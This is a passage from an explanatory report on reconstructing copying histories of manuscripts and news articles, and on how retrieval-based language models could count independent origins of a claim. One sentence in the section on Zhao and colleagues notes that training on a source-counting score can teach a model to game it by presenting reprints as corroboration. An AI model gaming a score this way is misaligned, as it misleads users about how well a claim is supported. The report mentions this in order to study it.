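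In the true tree, A is two links from B, through the agency's story, and three from D. The distances are the same in the program's tree, so B is closer to A in both and the triplet earns one point. For C and D, the distances from A are two and three in the true tree but three and three in the program's, so that triplet earns half a point. Over all twelve triplets, the program gets ten points out of a possible twelve, or 83%. It loses points for pairing A with B, which are no closer to each other than to C, and for treating C as D's sibling when C was D's source. A tree that wrongly paired A with D and B with C would get five points, or 42%.

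Random guesses score about 50% on average and a perfect tree scores 100%, so a score of 76% is only about halfway between them. Merivuori and Roos at one point define the score as the percentage of triplets on which the trees differ, but this is a slip, since they also give identical trees 100%.

The score also does not show which document was copied from which. The University of Helsinki provides a separate measure of this, based on which of two documents is closer to the root. Neighbour joining, which does not try to find the root, scores 58% on this measure for *Heinrichi*, where guessing would again give about 50%.

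### Results on the three texts

Roos, Heikkilä and others used these data in a public challenge and added the scores of several existing methods for comparison. The table shows, as percentages, some of the results that the University of Helsinki published.

| Method | *Heinrichi* | *Parzival* | *Notre Besoin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHM (compression and parsimony) | 76.0 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Parsimony | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
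| Neighbour joining | 64.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| Clustering by short runs of text | 64.4 | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| Least squares (best fit to the distances) | 64.2 | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| ParsimonySplits (draws a network) | 56.8 | 83.7 | 71.6 |
| CompLearn (compression distance) | 52.7 | 81.5 | 70.6 |

RHM did best on *Heinrichi* and *Notre Besoin*, and ParsimonySplits did best on *Parzival*. The scores for *Parzival* were close together, so almost any method works on a small, tidy family. Scores differed much more on *Heinrichi*, where ParsimonySplits scored near chance and CompLearn did no better than chance. Scores on *Parzival* would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method for *Heinrichi*.

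RHM's lead warrants some caution, because its inventors also organised the challenge and helped to make *Heinrichi*. They entered RHM outside the competition. Plain parsimony scores less than two points below RHM on *Heinrichi*, which suggests that much of RHM's advantage over distance methods comes from keeping individual readings instead of reducing each pair of texts to one number.

The challenge also included a real text, the legend of St Henry. An expert judged neither of the competing entries "plausible and useful" for it.

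A rough tree does not need much data. The medievalist Alaric Hall used a parsimony program on 52 places of variation from two excerpts of *Heinrichi*. He learned from Roos that the tree scored 64.9%, about the same as neighbour joining on the whole text (Hall 2010, *Phylip, and scoring*). Parsimony on the whole text, with more than 900 places of variation, scored less than ten points higher. This is mildly encouraging for news, where documents are short, though they would rarely have even 52 useful places. The fire reports had eight, of which three could affect the tree.

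### Missing passages

CompLearn's failure on *Heinrichi* was surprising because the software had reconstructed family trees of biological species very well. Merivuori and Roos traced much of the failure to the deleted passages, since compression distance makes texts that lack the same passage look more closely related.

They use four witnesses to show how this happens. V and W belong to one main branch, and Ca and F to another. V and Ca both lack a lot of text, mostly from the beginning. The table gives the compression distances before and after the gaps were randomly filled with text from the other witnesses.

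| Pair | True relation | Distance before filling | Distance after filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and W | same branch | 0.497 | 0.266 |
| Ca and F | same branch | 0.595 | 0.314 |
| V and Ca | different branches | 0.499 | 0.321 |
| W and F | different branches | 0.313 | 0.304 |

Before filling, the distances within the correct pairs added up to 1.092, and those within the wrong pairs, V with Ca and W with F, added up to 0.812. The software chose the wrong pairs because their total was smaller. After filling, the correct pairs totaled 0.580 and the wrong pairs 0.625, so it chose the correct ones.

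For the whole of *Heinrichi*, filling the gaps raised CompLearn's score from 53% to 61%. The three main branches, previously mixed together, were now mostly intact. Two other compression programs improved by a similar amount. Missing text was not the only problem, however, since CompLearn's score was still 15 points below RHM's.

Merivuori and Roos also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that two otherwise identical witnesses will look closer to each other than to a complete text if the passage they both lack is longer than what either lacks alone and no more than a quarter of the complete text. Scattered gaps rarely meet this condition, but two excerpts that a retriever has cut at the same length might well do so.

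Counting differences word by word also makes short texts look more closely related to the others than they are. Suppose three full articles each differ from one another at 8 of 40 places, and a retriever returns a fourth as an excerpt that covers only 10 of those places. If the excerpt differs from the others at the same rate, it will show only two differences from each and look like the closest relative of all three. Roelli, in *On the Usability of Available Digital Tools for Reconstructive Textual Editing*, describes this effect in manuscripts, where short texts end up near the centre of the tree, and knows of no method that solves it. One workaround is to build separate trees for groups of witnesses with about the same amount of text, and then join them.

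A retrieval system can fix this by fetching the full documents before comparing them. If it has only excerpts, it should compare the passages that both contain and divide the number of differences by the number of places compared. Two excerpts with no passage in common give no evidence either way about copying, so a program should record the relationship as unknown. Filling in missing text with words drawn at random from other versions is a poor substitute here, because unrelated news reports are not versions of the same text.

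### Newer tests

The master's thesis *Computational Stemmatology* (Zammit, 2024) represented each witness of *Heinrichi* by its words and its runs of two and three words, giving more weight to those found in few witnesses. It then connected the surviving witnesses by the shortest possible set of links, without adding hypothetical documents. The resulting tree scored 82.3%, compared with 76% for RHM.

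That is a good result for a simple method, but the same method scored only 71.6% on *Parzival*, where neighbour joining got 81.5%. Zammit raised the neighbour-joining score to 84.4% by repeating the analysis on 100 random resamplings of the places of variation and keeping the groupings that appeared in more than half of the trees. The same procedure lowered the score on *Heinrichi* from 63.3% to 59.6%. The best method in 2024 still depended on the text. Scores also vary between studies. Parsimony got 74.4% on *Heinrichi* in the challenge but 67.2% in Zammit's test with the same software, perhaps because Zammit made a new alignment of the texts.

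*Can the Language of the Collation be Translated into the Language of the Stemma?* (2022) describes a neural network that uses a machine translation approach and correctly placed the vast majority of *Parzival*'s end-of-branch copies. The network adds a copy to an existing tree rather than building one. That might be enough for an assistant that already has a tree of reports and finds one more article.

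Computers can also do the copying, which makes large tests easier to run. Zammit generated families of up to 50 versions from each of 100 Reuters news articles of 500 to 750 words, by misspelling words, swapping synonyms, adding or removing adjectives and adverbs, or paraphrasing sentences. The reconstruction programs found most of the links between versions when the direction of copying was ignored. Methods that compare numerical representations of word meaning did worse than methods that simply count words. They almost never identified the original article in the paraphrased families, though they usually came within a few links of it.

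In those families, accuracy rose as Zammit paraphrased more of the sentences, because trees are reconstructed from the differences between copies, and near-identical copies have few. Such copies make counting origins simpler, since they are the easiest to recognise as one story. Zammit's paraphrases often changed only a word or two, so they are weak evidence about a journalist's rewrite.

Rey and Robert-Hayek (2026), in *Computational stemmatology*, still list benchmarking among the field's main problems. Their program StemmaBench generates an artificial tradition from any text, with misspellings, omissions and repetitions at rates the user chooses. In their example, the misspelling "ckildren" enters the opening of a children's book, and further copies repeat it. A human scribe would almost certainly have corrected it. Such generated errors are easier to trace than real ones, so tests that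 use them may overstate how accurate a method is.

### Real texts and the value of expert judgement

For real manuscripts, a reconstructed tree can only be compared with an editor's stemma, which may also be wrong. Roelli made this comparison for two Latin texts. One was the *Liber Aurelii*, a medical work that survives in three versions and that Roelli had already edited by traditional methods. The sample was one chapter, about 750 words long in the main version.

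Neighbour joining kept the three versions apart but misplaced several manuscripts. RHM, which had performed best on *Heinrichi*, did significantly worse. Roelli and Bachmann's automatic weighting of variants found the obvious pairs of close relatives but misplaced three lines of descent. The most serious mistake was placing the shortened version too close to the centre. Roelli concludes that such software was of little help for this text.

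The software was somewhat more helpful for the *Centiloquium*, a collection of astrological sayings that Plato of Tivoli translated from Arabic in 1136 and Gerard of Cremona later revised. From a sample of about 3,000 words in forty manuscripts, it correctly separated the original translation from the revision and found most of the known groups within the revision. But Roelli first had to remove the most obviously mixed manuscripts by hand to get clear groups. In the *Liber Aurelii*, adding the corrections that one medieval reader had copied from another branch disturbed the whole tree, and even separated two closely related manuscripts at the far end.

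The evidence is mixed on whether trees improve when an expert chooses the variants, as traditional editors would expect. The tree for the *Liber Aurelii* improved somewhat when Roelli used 14 hand-picked errors, but Roelli had picked them after working out the stemma, so the test was partly circular. Roelli also cites a 2004 study of an English poem by John Lydgate, in which Matthew Spencer and colleagues gave extra weight to omissions and changes of meaning, and the tree hardly changed.

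These results are consistent with each other if expert judgement matters mainly for the oldest divisions. In Roelli's experience, the outermost groups, made up of close relatives, stay the same under almost any change in the weights, while the upper branches, which connect the main families, shift easily. Human editors also find the upper branches hardest. With news, a program is likewise likely to group near-identical reprints reliably, but to be less reliable at determining whether two groups of reports go back to one press release, because that depends on the upper branches.

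Programs are not yet good at choosing significant variants. The automatic method's list of the twenty most significant readings in the *Centiloquium* included some that the text's editor, Emanuele Rovati, had also picked. But the two readings it ranked highest, a changed verb ending and the spelling of "auctor" as "autor", were trivial.

A 2026 test used a still more tangled text, the medieval French *Bible historiale*. Its book of Exodus survives in 144 manuscripts, according to the Scuola Normale Superiore's *The Bible historiale*. *Quantitative Stemmatology and Open Recensio* (2026) reports a preliminary analysis of eight of them. In an "open recensio", copyists mixed sources so much that an editor cannot choose readings mechanically from the stemma. The analysis found stable groups, some of which cut across the stages in which medieval editors had revised the work. In places it supported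 scholars' judgement, and in others the text was hard to reconstruct mechanically. The results were compared with an earlier scholar's hypotheses about Genesis, a different book of the same Bible, so the comparison cannot show how many of the groups are right.

### Good answers from bad trees

Most editors want a tree in order to recover the author's words, but the accuracy of the recovered text is a poor measure of the tree's accuracy. *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora* (Hoenen, 2015) shows that an inaccurate tree can still yield a nearly correct text. Hoenen built trees for *Parzival* and *Notre Besoin* with a program that looks for the most probable tree. They scored 51% and 55%, barely better than chance. Hoenen then used them to reconstruct the original texts, taking the most common reading at each branching point and working back to the root. The reconstructions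 matched the true originals in 96% and 97% of all words.

Much of that success came from words that were the same in every copy. Choosing readings at random would have been right 80% and 76% of the time. Where the copies disagreed, Hoenen's method was still right 88% and 94% of the time, but a majority vote among all the copies, with no tree, did about as well, at 87% and 95%. In these small families, early mistakes were rarely copied often enough to outnumber the correct readings.

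Similarly, if most reports of an event are correct, a search assistant will usually give the correct answer even if it is badly wrong about who copied whom. Its accuracy on questions with known answers therefore cannot show whether it has counted independent sources correctly or whether its confidence is justified.

### Measuring what a retrieval system needs

The triplet score is no better for this purpose, because it measures relative distances within one family. Suppose fifty newspapers reprint an agency's story directly. Every reprint is two links from every other, so all the true distances tie. A program that found no connection between any of the fifty would also produce only ties, so it would score 100% despite counting fifty origins instead of one. A tree with a low score can also give the right count. The tree of fire reports that scored 42% got the relationships within the family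 badly wrong, but it still put all four reports in one family, which is all that counting origins requires.

A tree with a high score can still have mistakes at its upper levels. Zammit describes the *Heinrichi* tree that scored 82.3% as grouping six witnesses from one main branch with witnesses from another.

When weighing two reports as evidence, it matters whether they share an origin for the claim. Pairwise precision is the proportion of the pairs a system connects that share an origin, and pairwise recall is the proportion of the pairs sharing an origin that the system connects. The five fire reports make ten pairs, and six of these share an origin (all the pairs among A, B, C and D). The table shows the effects of different mistakes. Its last column applies the rule from the start of this report, assuming each counted origin is right 70% of the time.

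| Groups the system finds | Precision | Recall | Origins counted | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, E (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.845 |
| ABC, D, E (misses the rewrite) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.927 |
| ABCDE (merges everything) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.700 |
| AB, CDE (wrong groups) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.845 |
| A, B, C, D, E (finds no copying) | undefined | 0 | 5 | 0.986 |

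Missed copies make the reader overconfident and false connections make the reader underconfident, so a single accuracy figure would combine two opposite errors. The number of origins is not sufficient by itself either. In the fourth row, the system gets the right number by making two mistakes that cancel, and it would have put the watchman's and the agency's accounts in one group even if they had contradicted each other.

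Pairwise precision and recall can also mislead, because large families contain most of the pairs. Suppose a search returns fifty reprints of one story and a single independent report, and the system wrongly puts all 51 in one group. The fifty reprints make 1,225 pairs and the whole group makes 1,275, so precision is 96% and recall is 100%. But the system has counted one origin instead of two and missed the only corroboration. A test should therefore also report the error in the number of origins for each question. It should report overcounts and undercounts separately so that they don't cancel out in the average.

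None of the artificial traditions can provide these figures, because each contains a single family. Every pair of witnesses in *Heinrichi* is related, so a system that linked every pair would have perfect precision and recall. Adding *Parzival* would not help, because *Heinrichi* is in Finnish and *Parzival* is in English, so a program could separate the two families by language alone. A better test would need several people to report on the same event independently, and others to copy, cut and rewrite those reports while someone recorded which text came from which.

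## Detecting copies in news and web documents

News outlets copy one another every day, but nobody records who copied whom, so researchers have to infer how much news is copied from the articles themselves. The methods for doing this are simpler than tree-building. Most only sort articles into groups with a common source, which is enough to count origins.

### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a public archive of news pages, covering 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Their program linked 37,705 of them (18.9%) to a near-copy at another outlet. The true rate must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive. When two outlets ran a story and one article was sampled, the other was missing about 72% of the time.

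The linked articles formed 12,243 groups, of which 7,550 covered two outlets, 3,858 covered three to five, and 835 covered more than five. The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs to find out why the articles matched.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| Licensed syndication other than agency stories | 22 |
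| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

Looking only for agency stories would miss more than half of the 123 genuine cases. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but they are fairly trustworthy. Two researchers separately labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, including some pairs the program had not linked. They always agreed on whether there was real copying or a shared source, though not always on which kind.

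Other studies have found higher rates, partly because they measured different things. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, collected a month of articles (about 162,000) from leading British and American news sites, along with the output of four news agencies. Agency text made up 27.3% of the content. With the agencies' own text for comparison, Nicholls could recognise an agency story even when only one site had used it, whereas Metales and colleagues could detect one only if two outlets ran it. The choice of sites also mattered, since Mail Online and the Washington Post published many agency stories unchanged.

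Nicholls cites even higher figures from earlier work. In a 2008 study of British newspapers, Justin Lewis and colleagues judged that 30% of items depended wholly on agency copy and another 19% drew heavily on it. Jelle Boumans and colleagues estimated in a 2018 study of Dutch news that 48% of articles were based mainly on agency copy.

The estimates for press releases are much further apart. Lewis and colleagues traced 19% of newspaper stories mainly or wholly to public relations material, while Nicholls matched only 0.05% of the text to press releases. Nicholls had releases from only one distributor, and many public relations firms now email theirs directly to journalists. Journalists may also rewrite press releases more thoroughly than agency stories. The low figure is therefore more likely due to the difficulty of tracing press releases than to journalists rarely using them.

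### From word sequences to groups

Comparing articles word for word would be slow, and a single inserted sentence would throw the comparison out of step. Metales and colleagues used a standard alternative:

1. Take the first 2,000 characters of each article and list every run of five consecutive words. The runs overlap, so an article of 304 words has 300 of them.
2. Measure how similar two articles are by dividing the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in the two together. This is their Jaccard similarity, which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they have all the same runs.
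3. Estimate the similarity from a short summary of each article instead of calculating it in full. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps the smallest number from each article and repeats this with 64 different functions.
4. Use these summaries to pick out pairs that are likely to match, and link those from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6.
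5. Put all articles that are connected by links into one group, even if some of them are linked only through others.

The third step, known as MinHash, works because every run in the two articles has the same chance of receiving the smallest number. The articles have the same smallest number only if it belongs to a run they share, and the chance of this equals their Jaccard similarity. If 48 of the 64 numbers match, the estimated similarity is 0.75. Most of the time saved comes from the fourth step, because 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs.

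The measure is sensitive to small changes in wording. The sentence "The fire started in the loading bay at two" has five runs of five words. If another newspaper changes "started" to "began", three of those runs change. The two sentences then share two of eight distinct runs, a similarity of 0.25.

In a longer text, changing one word lowers the similarity much less, but scattered changes add up. Changing fifteen well-spaced words in a 304-word article lowers the similarity to 0.6, even though 95% of the words are still the same. Cutting the last 30% of the article and changing nothing else lowers it less, to about 0.7.

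The fifth step could merge unrelated stories if A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C have little in common. This rarely happened. Among groups with at least three articles, only 5% contained a pair with similarity below 0.6, and 98% of articles were near-copies of the earliest in their group.

### Precision and recall

In the labelled sample, 82% of the linked pairs reflected real copying or a shared source. All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers first removed every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, precision rose to 97%, but they lost seven genuine links.

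Nicholls had the same problem with runs of seven words. In a manual check, every run that occurred at least 100 times was a stock phrase, a recurring name or leftover web page text. One of the most common was the Associated Press copyright notice. It is useless for measuring how similar two stories are, but it shows that a story came from an agency, so a program should record such a notice before deleting it. Such credits were a good guide to agency copying in Nicholls's data, where three quarters of the articles without one contained at most 1% agency text.

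To measure recall, Metales and colleagues copied 200 articles and edited each copy as a newspaper might edit an agency story, removing the dateline, the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these copies to their originals. The researchers then had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the same articles in new words while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. Their typical similarity to them was about 0.05, far too low for any reasonable threshold.

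Finding out which article came first is a separate problem. Nicholls describes the publication times on most news sites as deeply unreliable. Some pages showed a publication time later than the time Nicholls's program downloaded them. Nicholls instead used the download times, which were accurate to about 15 minutes. A research assistant that searches for a story days later cannot use this method.

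### Looking for new names

A rewrite changes the words of a story but usually keeps its names and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event separately usually brings in new ones. Metales and colleagues turned this into a test. A language-processing program extracts the names, places, dates, numbers and quotations from two reports on a similar subject. The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that the earlier one lacks:

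novelty = (items in the later report but not in the earlier one) / (all items in the later report).

If the novelty is below 0.4, the test treats the later report as a copy.

In the harbour fire example, rewrite D has five items, excluding the damage: 47 firefighters, the owner Tholen, an alarm at 2.20, the harbour master Reus and 3 injured. Reprint C has all of these except Tholen, which it spells Tolen, so D's novelty against C is 1/5, or 0.2, and the test links them. D's novelty is 3/5 against reprint A, which has the correct alarm time and harbour master's name, so the test does not link those two.

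The harbour reporter's article, E, has a novelty of 2/5 against A, just enough to keep it separate. But its two new items, 74 firefighters and the name Tholen, are new only because the agency got them wrong. Without those errors, E would have had no new items among these five, and the test would have classified it as a copy unless it also contained details of its own, such as the watchman's name. Full articles contain many more items, so this misclassification is less likely in practice.

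Manuscript scholars also use names, but to work out how texts are related. At a 2022 workshop described in the University of Bergen's *Studia Stemmatologica*, Elisa Cugliana explained how names helped to place a German translation of Marco Polo's travels in that work's family tree. Translators tend to keep names as they find them, so a garbled name can pass from one language to another and show which manuscript the translator used. The novelty test counts Tholen as new information but gives no extra weight to a shared mistake such as Reus.

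### Why 0.98 and 17% can both be right

The test was very good at telling machine rewrites from independent reports. Metales and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen independent report has a higher novelty than a randomly chosen rewrite. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for each of the three rewriting models when their rewrites were compared with 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had both judged to be independent reports of one event. With the threshold at 0.4, the test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs. Comparing the articles' words, with more weight on rare ones, worked about as well.

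Yet the test recognised only 11 of 63 pairs (17%) in which journalists had used the same source, such as an agency story or an interview. Part of the gap between 17% and 0.98 arises because the first is recall at one threshold and the second is an AUC. But the AUC for the journalists' articles was also low, at 0.61 to 0.63, so a different threshold would not have helped much. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have caught 30% of the same-source pairs and wrongly flagged five of the 100 independent ones.

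The main reason is that the researchers had told the models to keep every name and number, the details the test relies on, while a journalist who reworks an agency story often adds a local name or a figure from an earlier article. The typical novelty was 0.21 for phi4's rewrites, 0.57 for the journalists' articles and 0.68 for independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to invent a few details so that the copy would look like separate reporting, the test caught 74% of the rewrites instead of 91%.

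The ordinary comparison of five-word runs did much better on the journalists' articles, with an AUC of 0.90, because some of these articles keep long passages from their source. The program described above would still have missed them, because it links only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6, and the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs below 0.2. A much lower threshold might catch many of them, but it would also link more documents that share only quotations or stock phrases.

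Nicholls used a low threshold of this kind, ignoring an article's overlaps only if they made up less than 5% of its text. In a manual check, every pair that shared at least 20% of its seven-word runs had a real connection, though sometimes only because both articles quoted the same speech or social media posts. Such articles may be separate evidence of what the speaker said, but not of whether it was true.

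A detector for news therefore needs at least two tests, one for shared wording and one for shared details. Even together, they will miss some articles that a journalist has both reworded and expanded.

### Showing a model one report per group

Once a program has grouped the reports, the simplest way to use the groups is to show the language model only the earliest report from each. Metales and colleagues tested this method on models that judge which news claims another model may learn. The method doesn't rely on the judging model to discount copies, which two of their four models failed to do even when a note identified the copies.

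The researchers began with a simulation in which each false claim had one origin and ten exact copies. Half of the true claims had one origin, and the rest had two or three. The program missed 8% of copies, the rate measured earlier. The researchers then inserted a sentence stating a claim into each of 15,084 real articles and ran the detectors on them. The table gives the percentage of claims that each judge accepted.

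| Test and judge | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per group | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, copies: Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| Simulation, copies: phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Simulation, copies: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Simulation, copies: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |
| Real articles, copies: Llama 3.2 | 56 | 7 | 34 | 24 |
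| Real articles, copies: phi4 | 57 | 9 | 51 | 49 |
| Real articles, machine rewrites: Llama 3.2 | 62 | 9 | 34 | 24 |
| Real articles, machine rewrites: phi4 | 67 | 14 | 51 | 49 |
| Real articles, rewrites with invented details: Llama 3.2 | 62 | 25 | 34 | 24 |
| Real articles, rewrites with invented details: phi4 | 67 | 34 | 51 | 49 |

Filtering reduced acceptance of false claims in every row, usually with little loss of true ones. The exception was Llama 3.2, whose acceptance of true claims fell by ten points on the real articles. Copies had made it more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing them reduced its acceptance of both. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it usually accepted what the first report claimed.

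In the simulation, many false claims still got through because a single missed copy makes a claim appear to have two origins. If the program misses each copy 8% of the time, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Someone spreading a false claim can raise that chance by sending more copies.

The real articles gave better results, partly because a copy could join a group by matching either the original or any earlier copy in it. Misses also clustered among the rewrites of a few articles, which seem to be easy to disguise. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the sets of ten rewrites would have contained at least one, but only 15% did.

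Metales and colleagues acknowledge that their results for exact copies on real articles are too favourable, because they had found those copies with the same program they were testing. The results for rewrites do not have this flaw, but a language model produced all the rewrites. None came from a journalist who had reworked an agency story, the case that the novelty test handles worst. The judges also saw only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name, not the whole article.

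Fixed counting rules did worse than a judge in the simulation. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two groups instead let in 57% of the copied falsehoods and blocked the half of the true claims that had a single origin.

### Removing duplicates to save money

Developers of retrieval systems already remove duplicates, but mostly for reasons other than detecting copied sources. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Schelpe (2026) removed only passages that matched another character for character, to make prompts shorter and cheaper without changing the answers. This shrank a collection of 22 million mostly academic passages by just 0.16%, but it shrank a small collection that included successive versions of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers by 24%. A panel of models and human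 reviewers found that few answers changed materially.

Checking that answers stay unchanged is the right test for saving money, but it does not measure whether the model's confidence fell as it should. Exact matching also misses a copied passage if one newspaper has deleted the news agency's credit from it.

Other filters look for passages that add little to those already in the index. Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering*, shrank an index by 25% to 36% by comparing the names in passages, while retrieval stayed almost as accurate. Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, had a language model compare each new passage with the most similar ones already in the index. Their "New Information Score" estimates how much of a passage the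 existing ones leave unexplained. The method dropped 9.75% of passages on average, and the researchers judged it by speed, storage and retrieval quality.

Much of the repetition in these studies comes from systems that cut documents into overlapping pieces, and removing it does no harm. Removing repetition across different documents, however, could discard the evidence a reader most needs. If the harbour reporter had confirmed every detail of the agency's story and added nothing, the article would contain no new information in this sense, but it would still be independent corroboration. A filter that removes passages because they agree would remove this article just as it would remove a reprint.

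Zhao and colleagues' research on search assistants comes closest to counting origins. Their method checks, in order, whether a main claim in an answer has a citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, whether those sources go back to at least two origins, and how the answer handles agreement or conflict between sources. The answer's score, from 1 to 7, depends on the first check it fails. A small model trained to score answers this way gave exactly the right score for 83.9% of 1,160 test answers.

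Zhao and colleagues then used the small model's scores to train another model to write answers from a fixed set of retrieved documents. Its average score from a separate, larger model rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Training on a score can also teach a model to raise that score by presenting reprints as corroboration. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at questions whose supporting documents all had one origin, where no honest answer can score above 3. The method groups documents by origin but does not determine which document came from which.

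### Family trees of near-duplicate texts

Researchers in digital forensics had already tried to work out the order in which web documents were copied. Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016), in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, measured the distance between every pair of texts and connected the texts by the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then looked for the original, at first by choosing the text with the smallest total distance to all the others.

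They tested this on thousands of artificial families, which a program made from Reuters articles by swapping synonyms, adding spelling mistakes, and inserting or removing words and sentences. They also used successive versions of Wikipedia articles, whose true order is recorded. With the best distance measure for each collection, and ignoring the direction of copying, about 95% of the links were correct in the artificial families and 88% in the Wikipedia ones.

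Finding the original was much harder. The method identified it in about 30% of the artificial families and in fewer than 1% of the Wikipedia ones. Most Wikipedia histories are a single line of versions, so the text closest to all the others is in the middle, not at the start.

Training a classifier to recognise originals raised the success rate to 96–99% in the artificial families and to about 50% for Wikipedia. The first figure is misleading because human journalists had written the originals and a program had made all the changes, so the classifier only had to tell human writing from the program's. For Wikipedia, it could use length, since first versions tend to be short. Neither clue would help much in finding the original among five newspaper articles.

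Two features of the method limit its use on search results. It assumes that every text in the family is available, so if the agency's own story is missing, it treats one of the reprints as the ancestor. It also connects every text it is given, as the tree-building methods for manuscripts do. When Marmerola and colleagues applied it to student answers, some drawing on a Wikipedia article and others written without Wikipedia, it put the independent answers into the same trees as the copied ones.

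Later work has changed the features more than the task. *Practical Text Phylogeny for Real-World Settings* (Shen, Forstall and colleagues, 2018) compared texts using numerical representations of word meaning. These did about as well as other features on the earlier test collections, and the paper reported that they were highly effective for fan fiction based on fairy tales. At the 2022 workshop in Bergen, Armin Hoenen said that a shortage of training data was an obstacle to building such trees with deep learning, because no comprehensive database pairs published stemmas with the readings they are based on.

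Language models may also have made the direction of copying harder to infer. Earlier methods often inferred it from how easily one document could be produced from the other. *On the Origin of Synthetic Information by Means of Steganographic Inheritance* (2026) points out that a capable generative model may reconstruct a source from its derivative at least as easily as the derivative from the source. For example, a model could expand a short rewrite into something that looks like the full original.

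### A stemma for search results

As of December 2026, no published system seems to build a stemma over the documents a language model retrieves, although one could exist under another name. Some recent systems sound similar but do something else. In *LineageRAG* (2026), a "lineage" links a piece of evidence that a question requires to the passage that supplies it, not a document to its ancestors. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) deals with how beliefs should change when the history of each report is already known.

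A fair test of such a system would need real search results whose true origins are known. Nicholls's collection suggests that researchers could gather agency stories and press releases along with the articles that used them, then hide the stories and releases from the system and use them as the answer key. Newsrooms would have to supply records of which reporters had made their own enquiries. The key should list origins for each claim.

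The collection should include the cases that are hardest for current methods, especially rewrites in which journalists added details, and independent reports that agree on everything. It should also contain excerpts, and stories whose source is missing from the results. The researchers should not choose the copies with the detector they are testing. Metales and colleagues chose their exact copies that way. The researchers also should not make all the copies with a single program, because a system may learn to recognise that program, like the classifier that Marmerola and colleagues trained.

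The system would also have to improve on simpler methods, which can already group articles by comparing wording, names and agency credits. A stemma would be worth the extra work if it sorted out articles that combine two sources, or used a shared error to connect a rewrite to its source when the simpler methods had missed the connection. It could also identify the earliest available version, which is usually the best one to read.

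The last part of the test would give language models the finished stemmas and measure whether their confidence changes by the right amount. Some of the stemmas should be wrong, since a real system will make mistakes. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* recommends separate tests for information about descent that is missing, consistently misleading, or in conflict with the text of the reports. Each case needs its own rule for the right response. For example, if a stemma shows D as a copy of C but D's journalist describes interviewing the harbour master, the researchers must decide in advance how much weight to give that interview.

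## What the wording of documents cannot reveal

Better software would find some copies that current detectors miss. Other copies would escape any program that looks only at the text, because the evidence is gone or misleading. Manuscript editors know several ways this happens, and each has a counterpart among retrieved documents.

### Articles with two sources

The best-known problem is contamination, the mixing of text from two or more sources. Tuomas Heikkilä explains in Roelli's handbook that scribes usually mixed sources to improve a text. A scribe or reader who doubted a passage consulted another copy and wrote its reading in the margin. The next scribe copied the corrected version as a single text.

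Cardinal Bessarion, a fifteenth-century Greek scholar in Italy, owned a poor manuscript of Proclus's commentary on Plato's *Parmenides*. He corrected it twice, first from his own knowledge of Greek and Proclus and later from a second manuscript, and then ordered a clean copy. Caroline Macé remarks in the handbook that if the corrected manuscript had not survived, scholars might never have worked out where the clean copy belonged in the stemma. Mixing sources this way was common. Elisabetta Tonello and Paolo Trovato found signs of it in about 19% of the manuscripts of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and Heikkilä suspects the true figure is considerably higher.

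Journalists mix sources when they combine two agencies' stories. Suppose a second agency sent its own reporter to the harbour fire, and that reporter also named the loading bay and correctly counted 74 firefighters. A sixth newspaper's article, F, takes the cause of the fire and a quotation from the first agency but the number of firefighters from the second. The search returns F and the second agency's story, G, along with the original five articles. The information in these seven reports about where the fire started comes from three sources, the two agencies and the watchman.

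F has something in common with both agencies' stories, so a program that groups all connected articles together may merge the two agencies and count two origins instead of three. If each origin is right 70% of the time, that lowers the probability of the claim from 0.927 to 0.845. If the search had missed G, the program would probably make the opposite mistake and count three origins where there were only two. F would look like separate reporting, because nobody could have worked out the figure of 74 from the first agency's story.

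*An open problem in computational stemmatology* (Hoenen, 2019) proposes a diagram for representing such histories. It links each copy to one main source, and these links form an ordinary family tree. Extra links connect a copy to any secondary sources, which must be older than the copy. Hoenen also considers diagrams with several roots, for works such as the Homeric epics, where people may have written down different performances that copyists later mixed. News reports would need this version, since two agencies' stories have no common original.

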